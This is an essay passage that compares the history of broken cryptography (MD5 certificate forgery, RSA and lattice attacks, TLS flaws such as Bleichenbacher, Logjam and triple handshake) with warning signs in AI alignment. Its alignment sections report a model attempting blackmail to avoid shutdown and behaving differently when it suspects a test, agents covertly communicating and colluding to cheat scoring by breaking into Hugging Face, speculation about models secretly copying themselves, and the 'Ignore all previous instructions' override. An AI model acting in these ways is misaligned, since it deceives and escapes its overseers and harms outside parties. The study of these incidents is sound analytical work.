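The first two attacks on MD5 took little computation but were useless to a forger. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers's 1993 attack needed two different starting values, while MD5 uses a single fixed one. Hans Dobbertin's 1996 attack needed only one, but it wasn't the one MD5 uses. Dobbertin nonetheless advised people to stop using MD5 for signatures. Eight years later, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions from the correct starting value, with about 16 million times less work than the birthday bound.

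The cost then rises between 2004 and 2008 because forging a certificate takes a harder kind of collision.

### Forging a certificate with a chosen-prefix collision

In an ordinary collision, the two files begin identically and then differ in a few blocks of gibberish that the attacker can't choose. A forger can make some use of this, because some file formats can contain two texts and display one or the other depending on a single bit. The two colliding files can then look completely different when opened, but anyone who inspects the contents of either file will find both texts.

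In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes a different ending for each, so that both files have the same hash. The internal states now match, so the attacker can add the same text to both files and the hashes will still match.

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. A browser accepts it if the signature comes from a certificate authority that it trusts. The forgery works like this:

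1. The attacker drafts two certificates. One is an ordinary certificate for a website the attacker owns, and the other makes the attacker a certificate authority.
2. The attacker computes the colliding blocks. In the ordinary certificate they are part of the website's public key, which looks random anyway. In the other, they sit in a comment that browsers ignore.
3. The attacker asks a real authority for the ordinary certificate, and the authority signs its hash.
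4. The attacker copies the signature onto the second certificate. It is valid there too, because the hash is the same.

The attacker can now issue certificates that browsers will accept for any bank or email provider. In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues did this to RapidSSL, a commercial authority. The authority sets each certificate's serial number and dates, so the team had to predict them before starting a computation that took a day or more. They could do so because RapidSSL numbered its certificates in order and issued each one exactly six seconds after the request. A random serial number would have defeated the attack even with MD5 still in use. The team gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it.

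### Warnings that people ignored

When Sotirov and colleagues forged the certificate, RapidSSL was still using MD5, 12 years after Dobbertin's advice and four years after the first full collisions. The team had collected about 30,000 certificates from websites, and roughly 9,000 of them had MD5 signatures. RapidSSL stopped using MD5 within hours of the announcement.

Microsoft published an advisory about the attack but overlooked one of its own licensing services, which kept issuing certificates signed with MD5. Flame, spyware found on computers in the Middle East in 2012, used a certificate forged from one of these to pass itself off as a Windows update. Stevens later showed that Flame's makers had used an unpublished version of the chosen-prefix attack. Published papers therefore show only the latest date by which an attack became possible. A government may discover it earlier, as the NSA,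 along with IBM, did with differential cryptanalysis.

Browser makers and certificate authorities made better use of the warning about SHA-1. The authorities agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016. Some wanted an extension but dropped the idea after the 2015 result. Chrome stopped accepting the certificates in January 2017, a month before the first full collision. SHA-1 lasted much longer elsewhere. NIST's deadline for phasing it out comes 25 years after the first attack on the full function and ten years after a chosen-prefix collision cost about the price of a new car.

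So the warnings lasted for years, and much of that time went unused. Replacing a hash function costs money now, while a theoretical break hasn't harmed anyone yet and no one knows when it will become practical.

### Turning bits into years

Cryptographers can estimate when a theoretical break will become practical. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, of what a SHA-1 collision would cost. Walker assumed that the attack would take about 2^60 operations and that the price of computing would halve every 18 months. He projected a cost of $2.77 million in 2012, about $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021.

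By early 2020 a SHA-1 collision actually cost about $11,000, roughly a sixth of what Walker's figures imply for that year, mainly because graphics cards did the work more cheaply than ordinary processors. Walker's estimate was therefore off by less than three bits, or about four years. On Walker's assumption, each bit of security delays a practical attack by 18 months, so the 11 bits that SHA-1 lost in 2005 brought one more than 16 years closer.

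This also works for machines that don't exist yet. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million noisy (error-prone) qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. If the new attack takes nearly the whole week, the total work is about the same (160 million qubit-hours in the first estimate and up to 168 million in the second), but the machine can be one-twentieth the size.

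These forecasts account well for cheaper hardware but poorly for new ideas, so an estimate like Walker's is best read as the time left if nobody finds a better attack. The cost of attacking MD5 and SHA-1 fell in steps because attackers spent years improving the same basic technique. But SIKE went from NIST candidate to a complete break on a laptop within weeks, and one paper cut HAWK-512's security by 42 bits.

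### RSA-1024 and faster engineering

AI could shorten the warning time by finding new ideas sooner or by turning published ideas into working attacks faster. There is already good evidence for the second.

One attack forges RSA signatures without finding the private key. The attacker needs access to a device that will sign numbers of the attacker's choosing. After collecting enough of these signatures, the attacker can compute a signature on a new number with much less work than factoring the key would take. Cryptographers have known this since 2007, when they tested the attack on 512-bit keys. In September 2026, a team carried it out on a 1,024-bit key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) called the technique practical at that size and said it lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

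That computation took five months. In November, cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria had two AI agents repeat it on the same key, according to SecurityLab's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs. They finished the attack in 3.2 days, using 391 years of single-core processor time instead of 1,380. Factoring the key directly would take between half a million and a million core-years.

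Most of the improvement came from better code and organisation, not new mathematics. The agents also had up to 300,000 processor cores, and they attacked a software imitation of the signing device, whereas the September team had used real hardware. Still, the calendar delay fell from five months to less than a week without a new theorem or a new generation of chips.

The attack needs about four billion signatures on chosen numbers, and it doesn't work if the device hashes each message itself before signing. NIST has long forbidden new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, and SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

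DeepMind's second result concerns factoring many keys at once. The preparation would take about as much computation as factoring one 1,024-bit key, and an attacker could then factor each further key with about a thirtieth of the usual computation. Factoring a hundred keys would take a little more computation than factoring four does now. This is a theoretical estimate, because nobody has written the program.

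The pace of factoring records has also increased. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics cards to factor RSA-896, a test number of 896 bits, in September 2026. The previous record, RSA-260, had stood for 16 days. RSA-250, the number before that in the same series, was factored in 2020.

The evidence that AI finds new ideas is more recent, and HAWK is one example. For *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Olejnik and Naskrecki had AI agents generate many possible attacks on published designs, most of them wrong, and kept only those that survived exact calculation. Eight designs failed at settings or claims their designers had stated. In one, an electronic voting protocol, voters under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. These designs went from no known attack to a demonstrated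 one in a single step. However, the flaws were in what the designers had built on top of the hard problems, not in the problems themselves, which far more people had studied.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's more optimistic view that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because many new standards are still under consideration. That holds for schemes that nobody depends on yet, but for schemes already in use the shorter warning is bad news. It is too early to measure how much shorter the warning has become, and the weaknesses announced on 5 December 2026 can't help with that yet because the methods are secret.

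### The lattice results of November 2026

The most important theoretical result so far is the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, after showing drafts to the US government. It concerns the structured lattices behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

The news leaked first. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of how Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then worked out the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. (A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess it.)

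A structured lattice is built from a number of components, k, each of size n. The repeating structure makes keys smaller and encryption faster. As Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, the most practical attacks ignore the structure and treat the lattice like any other. Anthropic's quantum algorithm uses it. Its running time is roughly

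n^(p(k) × log n)

where p(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

If p(k) were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the cost at n = 256 would be 256^8, or 2^64. Doubling the size of each component to n = 512 would raise the cost to 512^9, or 2^81, adding 17 bits of security. Against an attack that took 2^n operations, the same doubling would add 256 bits, raising the cost from 2^256 to 2^512.

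But breaking ML-KEM would take far more than 2^64 operations, because this example leaves out a factor that multiplies the exponent. If that factor were 16, the attack would already take 2^1024 operations at n = 256. The independent reviewers found that the true number is far above 2^1000. The number also grows with k, which the standards raise to increase security. Aaronson thinks the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

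Anthropic's algorithm is not yet even a theoretical break of ML-KEM by the strict definition under which the biclique attack counts as a break of AES. The 2005 attack on SHA-1 beat the birthday bound on the function people were using. Anthropic's algorithm is much slower than earlier attacks on the lattices people are using, and it becomes faster only when n is far larger than in those lattices. It did overturn the belief that no quantum computer could gain so much from the structure.

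The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose reviewers come from universities and industry, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* in 2026. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future but leaves open whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break the systems they use now with far fewer resources. It also advises them to choose the highest security level they can support and, where possible, to combine schemes based on different mathematics.

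CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are slower to use, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that three other papers released the same day strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence of their security. It wants AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent, since people can learn from failed attacks only if they hear about them.

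Ryan advises organisations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys or algorithms is more likely to cause a leak than the new attack is. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues for relying more on hash functions, which have less structure for AI to exploit. He has a commercial interest in this advice because his company, StarkWare, is built on hash functions, but he recommends using several approaches rather than switching entirely.

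In a footnote in its assessment, the group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. It calls them "slightly subexponential" and doesn't name them. The attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held belief that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. About a month after Anthropic and OpenAI had both posted refutations, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

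*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), dated 21 November, may describe one of these attacks or something similar. It lists ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. Its attack on a simplified problem of size N takes about 2^(cN/√log N) operations, for some constant c. The divisor √log N is about 3.2 when N is 1,000 and only 4.5 when N is a million, so the saving grows extremely slowly. The paper does not claim a practical attack, and it says that astronomically large thresholds rule out any estimate of when its attack would beat existing ones.

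Structured lattices thus had two kinds of theoretical bad news within a month. There had also been two false alarms, and false alarms make it easier to put off acting on a real warning. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, then withdrew the claim after someone found a bug (Aaronson, 2024, *That IACR preprint*). In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon posted another such algorithm, and fprox (2026) soon added a "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*

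### Theoretical breaks in alignment

In alignment, the closest equivalent to a theoretical break is a model that misbehaves in an artificial test. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic said it had seen nothing like this in real use.

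Many people didn't worry about the scenario because it was contrived. Its designers had closed off most of the model's other options. Dobbertin's 1996 collision was also contrived, since it needed a starting value that MD5 never uses, but it still pointed to a real weakness. Attacks on MD5 progressed largely by removing artificial conditions like this one. Attackers first removed the need for two different starting values, then the need for a nonstandard starting value, and then the need for the colliding messages to begin identically.

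Alignment researchers could keep a similar list for each failure and record which conditions later experiments remove, but they don't know which conditions matter. Cryptographers could see that Dobbertin's attack would produce a collision in MD5 once it worked from the right starting value. In the blackmail test, the most important condition may have been whether the model believed the situation was real. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that the artificial setting can hide a failure as well as produce one.

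### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", meaning an incident that does limited harm but shows that worse is possible. The break-in happened without several of the artificial conditions. Hugging Face was a real company, and nobody had told the agents to attack it or specifically trained them to misbehave.

According to Astral Codex Ten's account of an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, there had been an earlier warning in June, when some agents found a way to communicate. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and shut it down, but did not work out what was happening. In July, agents found another way to communicate. They realised that some of their assigned problems were impossible, and set out to cheat the scoring together. Over 90 percent of the agents on the message board at the time joined the attack on Hugging Face.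 They knew it was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but the doubts rarely stopped them. They got in but found nothing useful about the scoring, and then an outside process shut most of them down.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company acted much faster than most users of MD5 did, although it took a second incident to get all these measures in place.

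RapidSSL also acted quickly once the forged certificate was its own, while Microsoft failed to apply the lesson to one of its services. A warning shot seems to work best on the organization it hits, especially in getting it to fix the exact fault that caused the incident. There is also less control over the harm. Sotirov and colleagues deliberately gave their forged certificate an expiry date in the past, but nobody took such a precaution in the July break-in.

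### Whether alignment has anything like bits

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside experts who investigated the break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months agents would be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Alexander thinks the agents still lacked a more persistent task, a better understanding of their own situation, and greater capabilities. These are informed judgements, but nobody can turn them into a date the way Walker turned 2^60 operations into a price.

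The narrower claim that a model won't give dangerous instructions can be measured in something like bits of security, since an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts takes about 2^13 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. This let them forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The extrapolation holds for one model and one source of prompts, however, and an attacker who invents a new type of prompt can upset it, much as a new idea upset the estimates for HAWK.

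Walker's calculation combined the falling price of computing with the amount of work the attack needed. For hidden goals, only the first has a known counterpart. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI models complete about half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years, which shows how fast an opponent's resources are growing. The counterpart to the work needed would be how capable a model must be to act successfully against its developers, together with whether its training has left it inclined to try.

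Failure rates in tests aren't enough on their own to estimate the time between a theoretical break and a practical one, because each new model is a different target, trained partly on the failures of the old ones. If the blackmail rate falls from 96 percent to zero over several models, the training may have worked, or the newer models may recognise the test.

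## Repairing a protocol in use: from SSL to TLS 1.3

A falling failure rate can mislead in ordinary software too, because a patch can stop an attack without removing the flaw that allowed it. Patches to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections, did this repeatedly. People have attacked and repaired TLS in public for more than 20 years, so its history is a good test of how much trial and error can achieve.

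### What TLS does

A browser uses TLS whenever it opens an address that begins with "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) states that TLS should prove the server's identity, keep the data private and reveal any tampering, even if an attacker controls the whole network. TLS doesn't hide how much data the two sides exchange.

Each connection begins with a handshake. In TLS 1.2 and earlier, a common form went like this:

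1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server replies with its choice of method, a random number of its own, and a certificate containing its public key.
3. The browser makes up a secret, encrypts it with that public key and sends it.
4. Both sides compute the same shared keys from the secret and the two random numbers.
5. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a code computed from the keys and everything sent so far. If an attacker has altered any of it, the codes won't match.

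The browser and server then use the shared keys to encrypt the data. Instead of step 3, they can use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a number computed from a private number, and both then compute the same secret.

The browser company Netscape designed the protocol in the 1990s as the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). *TLS*, a lecture for students by Paterson, lists the first version as "broken at birth", so the public history begins with the second. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, took over the protocol in 1996 and renamed it TLS.

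| Version | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | Deprecated in 2011 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | Deprecated in 2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | Deprecated in 2021 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | Deprecated in 2021 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | Officially obsolete since 2018, still in use |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | Current, with a revised text from July 2026 |

### Bleichenbacher's attack

Before a browser encrypts its secret with RSA, it pads the secret to the length of the key. The padded block begins with the bytes 0 and 2. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher noticed that servers sent a distinctive error message when a decrypted block had the wrong format.

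That message is enough to decrypt a recorded secret. RSA encrypts a block m as m^e mod N, where e and N make up the public key. An attacker who multiplies this by s^e gets the encryption of m × s, without knowing m. The attacker sends the result to the server, and the error message reveals whether m × s (mod N) begins with 0 and 2. This happens less than once in 30,000 tries, but each success narrows the range of possible values for m, until only one remains. Cryptographers call a server that leaks this information a padding oracle.

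Servers using TLS 1.0 were supposed to hide the error by continuing with a random secret after receiving a bad block, so that the handshake would fail later for no obvious reason. A safer padding scheme became available, but *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) explains that TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old one to stay compatible with earlier versions. Programmers therefore had to make a server behave identically after good and bad blocks, and any difference they overlooked made the attack possible again.

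In 2017 Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested how well programmers had managed this in *The ROBOT Attack*, looking for other signals such as timeouts, dropped connections and duplicate error messages. They found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook's and PayPal's. RSA uses the same operation to decrypt and to sign, so they could also use Facebook's private key to sign a message announcing that they had hacked Facebook.

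"Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat" used only minor variations on an attack that was 19 years old. The paper recommended that people stop encrypting secrets with RSA, which would have caused little disruption, since only about 1 percent of connections at the network company Cloudflare still did so. But owners of one vulnerable Cisco product line couldn't follow this advice, because their devices supported no other method and Cisco had discontinued the line and would not update it. In 2023 another variant, the Marvin attack, exploited differences in timing.

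### Vaudenay's attack and Lucky Thirteen

TLS had a similar problem after the handshake. In CBC mode, the sender added an authentication code to the message, padded the result to fill the last block, and then encrypted everything. The receiver therefore had to decrypt the message and process the padding before it could check the code. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) calls this order the wrong way round, since a receiver that checks the code first can reject an altered message without decrypting it.

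Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 how an attacker could exploit the order. In CBC mode, the receiver XORs each decrypted block with the previous encrypted block, so an attacker who flips a bit in one encrypted block flips the same bit in the next block of decrypted text. The shortest valid padding in TLS is a single byte of 0. The attacker makes the target block the last one, XORs the final byte of the block before it with each of the 256 possible values, and watches for padding errors. If the receiver accepts the padding when the value is 101, the last byte of the text was almost certainly 101, the letter e, because 101 XOR 101 is 0. The attacker can then work backwards through the block to recover the other bytes.

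TLS 1.1 required servers to process a message in nearly the same time whether its padding was right or wrong. Its designers knew a small timing difference remained, but didn't believe anyone could exploit it. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited it with an attack they called Lucky Thirteen, after the 13 bytes of header information that help make it possible.

The difference was a few hundred processor cycles, about a ten-millionth of a second. This was much smaller than the random delays on a network, so the attacker had to average over many attempts. In its simplest form, the attack needed about 2^23 (eight million) connections to recover one block, and the attacker had to be on the same local network as the target. If the attacker already knew a nearby byte, each further byte took about 2^13 connections. AlFardan and Paterson did not think this put ordinary users in significant danger,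 but they pointed out that attacks improve over time.

Paterson had helped to prove in 2011 that this part of TLS was secure if attackers could not tell why a decryption had failed. Lucky Thirteen showed that real servers didn't meet that condition, even when they followed the official advice. The repair took about 500 lines of code in OpenSSL, a popular TLS library, and researchers later found variants of the attack that still worked in some circumstances. Since 2008, TLS 1.2 had offered methods that safely combine encryption and authentication, but few servers and browsers supported it when Lucky Thirteen appeared.

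Many sites had avoided an earlier attack on CBC by switching to the cipher RC4, although researchers already knew that its output was biased. By 2015, van der Merwe and colleagues could use these biases to recover a six-character password that had been sent 2^26 times, succeeding within five guesses about 44 percent of the time. In February of that year, almost three-quarters of the popular sites in one survey still allowed RC4. The IETF banned it from TLS in March.

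### Forcing a connection onto an older method

An attacker who can get a browser and a server to use a weaker method doesn't need to break the best one they share. The Finished messages should prevent this, because they reveal any change to the list of methods, but attackers found several ways around them.

In 2014, Google researchers described POODLE, an attack that exploited browsers' practice of retrying a failed handshake with an older protocol version. Browsers did this because some servers handled new versions badly. An attacker could block handshakes until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which checked only the last byte of CBC padding. Each attempt to exploit this weakness had a 1 in 256 chance of revealing a byte of the user's login cookie. The Finished messages did not prevent this downgrade, because they protect only a single handshake and the browser had started a new one.

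Other attacks used options left over from the 1990s, when US law restricted exports of strong encryption. Software for foreign customers used "export" methods with 512-bit keys, and many servers still accepted them in 2015. The Logjam attack of that year worked like this:

1. The browser asks for an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the attacker changes the request to an export one.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime number and signs it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* identifies the flaw here, which is that the signature does not cover the choice of method. The attacker can present the reply as an ordinary exchange.
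3. The browser accepts the small prime. The attacker computes the secret and uses it to forge the Finished messages.

The attacker had to finish the third step while the browser was still waiting. This was possible because most of the work depends only on the prime, and 82 percent of vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of preparation, breaking a connection took about a minute. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. The FREAK attack, also from 2015, did something similar with RSA, using a bug that made browsers accept weak keys they had not requested.

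In 1996 David Wagner and Bruce Schneier described an attack that confused one method with another. Van der Merwe thinks that later designers forgot or ignored the warning. The IETF dropped export methods from TLS 1.1 in 2006, but that did not protect servers that still accepted TLS 1.0.

An old version could even endanger people who never used it. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could record modern TLS connections and decrypt some of them by sending Bleichenbacher-style queries to a server that still supported SSL 2.0 and used the same RSA key. Decrypting one of about a thousand recorded connections took 40,000 SSL 2.0 connections and 2^50 steps of computation, which rented computers could complete in less than eight hours at a cost of $440. A third of all secure web servers were vulnerable, 21 years after the release of SSL 2.0.

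### Three handshakes in a row

Some attacks worked without breaking a cipher or forcing a downgrade. TLS 1.2 allowed renegotiation, a new handshake inside an existing connection, which a server could use, for example, to ask a user for a certificate. In 2009 researchers found that the protocol did not tie the new handshake to the old one. An attacker could connect to a shop's server, send the beginning of an order, and then forward a victim's handshake over the same connection. The server would treat this handshake as a renegotiation and combine the attacker's order and the victim's login into a single request.

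The IETF's patch required each renegotiation to include the Finished messages of the previous handshake. A victim making a first connection had none to include, so the attack failed. In 2014 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues got around the patch with the triple handshake attack:

1. A victim connects to the attacker's website. The attacker connects to a target server and reuses the victim's secret and the random numbers from both sides. Both connections now have the same keys, because the keys depend on nothing else.
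2. The attacker interrupts both connections, and the victim resumes. Resumption skips the certificates, so the two handshakes are now identical, including their Finished messages.
3. The target server asks for a renegotiation with a user certificate, and the attacker relays everything between the server and the victim. The Finished messages from step 2 match, so the server accepts the victim's certificate and attributes to the victim whatever the attacker sent earlier.

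The patch had linked each handshake to the one before, but the keys still did not depend on who had taken part. Several teams had published proofs that the handshake was secure, but according to van der Merwe, no analysis before 2014 had fully considered how the different kinds of handshake interacted.

### Two ways to write a standard

*Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) called the process behind TLS 1.2 and its predecessors "design-release-break-patch". The IETF published a version, researchers broke it, and the IETF responded with an extension or a change to the next version.

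The reasons for this were understandable. When the IETF wrote those versions, the tools for analysing protocols were immature and few academics took part. Until about 2009, hardly anyone thought the attacks were practical enough to be urgent. Researchers also gained most by publishing a dramatic attack on a protocol used by millions of people. Van der Merwe observes that the people responsible for TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak part, and otherwise patched each problem separately.

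For TLS 1.3, the IETF switched to a process that Paterson and van der Merwe call "design-break-fix-release". It started work in spring 2014 and invited researchers to attack the drafts. SecurityWeek's *IETF Publishes TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* reports that the process took nearly four years and 28 drafts.

The designers of TLS 1.3 mostly removed features. They dropped RSA encryption of the shared secret, CBC mode, RC4, renegotiation and data compression, which the CRIME attack had exploited in 2012. The server now signs the whole handshake up to that point, including the choice of cryptographic methods, which prevents the tampering used in Logjam. The designers removed RSA encryption even though some companies objected. tlseminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* quotes a financial industry group's complaint that its members could no longer monitor their own networks by decrypting recorded traffic.

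TLS 1.3 does include some compromises. A new option lets a returning browser send data in its first message, which saves time but allows an attacker to resend it. Browsers and servers can also send a message that only older versions needed, because some network equipment would otherwise block the connection.

### A flaw found before release

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modeled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that checks every possible combination of actions by browsers, servers and attackers. They proved that the draft met its main goals, though they had to guide Tamarin by hand because it couldn't find such large proofs alone. Like most such proofs, theirs assumed that the ciphers were unbreakable.

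They then added a feature planned for the next draft, which let a server ask for a user's certificate late in a connection, and found an attack. Suppose that Alice is a user, Bob is a server and Charlie is the attacker:

1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each pair agrees on a key for resuming later.
2. Alice resumes her connection. Charlie resumes his with Bob at the same time and copies the random numbers from one to the other. The two handshakes now differ only in their Finished messages, which depend on the keys.
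3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a certificate. Bob requests a signature, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice. She signs a hash of her handshake that leaves out the Finished messages, so her signature is also valid for Charlie's connection. Bob now believes that Charlie is Alice.

This attack closely resembles the triple handshake attack, but nobody was using the feature yet. The next draft included the Finished messages in the signature. Someone had already suggested that change, but the working group hadn't known that security depended on it. The researchers reported the attack in October 2015, nearly three years before the IETF published TLS 1.3.

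### Selfie

All this analysis still missed an attack that Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described in 2019. It affects connections that use a key the two sides agreed on beforehand, instead of certificates. If a machine can act as both client and server with the same key, an attacker can send the machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error.

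nadim.computer's *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), a post by a co-author of one of the earlier analyses, explains how that team missed the attack. One of its models counted a login as correct even if the key had authenticated the client to itself. Another assumed that only one client and one server shared each key, which the standard didn't require. The proof of OCB2 had also failed because of an unchecked condition.

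The post argues that Selfie hardly matters in practice, because a client that talks to itself will usually receive nonsense and disconnect. This is convincing for web browsers, which rarely act as servers, but less so for peer-to-peer networks, where every machine acts as both client and server. Drucker and Gueron name such networks as a use for this kind of connection. Even so, Selfie is much less serious than DROWN, and users can avoid it by giving each client and server their own key.

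Older versions have been a bigger problem than flaws in TLS 1.3. In February 2018, about 90 percent of the roughly 150,000 popular sites in a regular survey still supported TLS 1.0, and 3.5 percent supported SSL 2.0. The revised TLS 1.3 standard, RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), forbids software from agreeing to use TLS 1.0 or 1.1. But it also contains new requirements for TLS 1.2, which it describes as obsolete.

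### Who can claim TLS

Nicholas Decker, who argued for improving AI by trial and error, could point to TLS as a success. People shopped and banked online throughout these two decades while researchers kept finding holes in the protocol. Nearly everything the designers dropped in TLS 1.3 had featured in an earlier attack, and the researchers who checked the drafts knew what to look for because they had seen TLS 1.2 fail. They might not have thought to check how different handshakes interact if nobody had discovered the triple handshake attack.

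Repeated repair worked because the failures were survivable. Attackers usually needed a position on the victim's network and thousands or millions of connections, and they often got only one cookie or password. Browser makers and most server owners could install a fix within weeks, and nothing in a faulty server worked against the fix. If one Bleichenbacher attack could have permanently disabled the web, there would have been no chance to learn from the variants found over the next 19 years.

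The other side can also point out that many of the failures were avoidable. The IETF had a warning about confused methods in 1996 and a safer padding scheme years before ROBOT. TLS 1.3, the one version that researchers attacked before its release, has held up best. Decker is therefore right that designers need experience of failure, but TLS 1.3 shows that they can get much of it before release.

### Correcting an AI model after release

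AI companies in 2026 use elements of both processes. They commonly release a strong model in stages, first to their own staff and outside testers, then to selected customers, and finally to the public. The earlier stages let them look for faults while few people depend on the model. But these stages are short compared with the years researchers spent on TLS 1.3. Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was rushed.

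The IETF could wait because people could keep using a patched TLS 1.2 and no competitor was about to publish a rival standard. An AI company that held back a model for four years would fall far behind. Van der Merwe found that large changes to the TLS 1.3 drafts could make an analysis obsolete within months. Those drafts eventually became a final standard, but AI models keep changing.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once, which is an advantage over the IETF. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew, within days, an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Nobody could have withdrawn SSL 2.0 that quickly, because thousands of separate owners had to turn it off.

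However, retraining can leave the cause of a fault in place, much as the patches to TLS did. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which users could type for 22 months to override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI then trained its models to give developers' instructions priority, but other attacks continued to exploit the same weakness, which is that a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string with no firm boundary between them.

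Williams-King and colleagues recommend designing models for safety from the beginning instead of adding it at the end of training. This is harder than it was for TLS, whose designers could delete CBC mode because they had a replacement that did the same job. A company can't delete a language model's ability to follow instructions written in ordinary text, because customers pay for that ability.

A company cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within two weeks somebody had posted them online. Other companies publish weights deliberately, which lets outsiders study a model far more closely than they could by sending it prompts. But a company that later finds a dangerous fault can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. The old copies are like the Cisco devices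 that will never get an update, except that some people may prefer the faulty version.

Even a model on the company's own computers can be recalled only while the company controls every copy. A flattering chatbot is easy to withdraw because it doesn't resist. But a system that had secretly copied itself elsewhere could keep running after the company shut down the original, and this is one of the failures that people who doubt trial and error worry about most.

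## Replacing cryptography before recorded data can be read

An AI company can't shut down a copy of its model that runs on somebody else's computers. Similarly, people who send encrypted messages can't delete a copy that an eavesdropper has stored. The eavesdropper may not be able to read it yet, but can keep it until somebody breaks the encryption. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Fixes like those made to TLS can't protect the stored copy, because a new version protects only the connections people make after installing it.

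### What an eavesdropper stores

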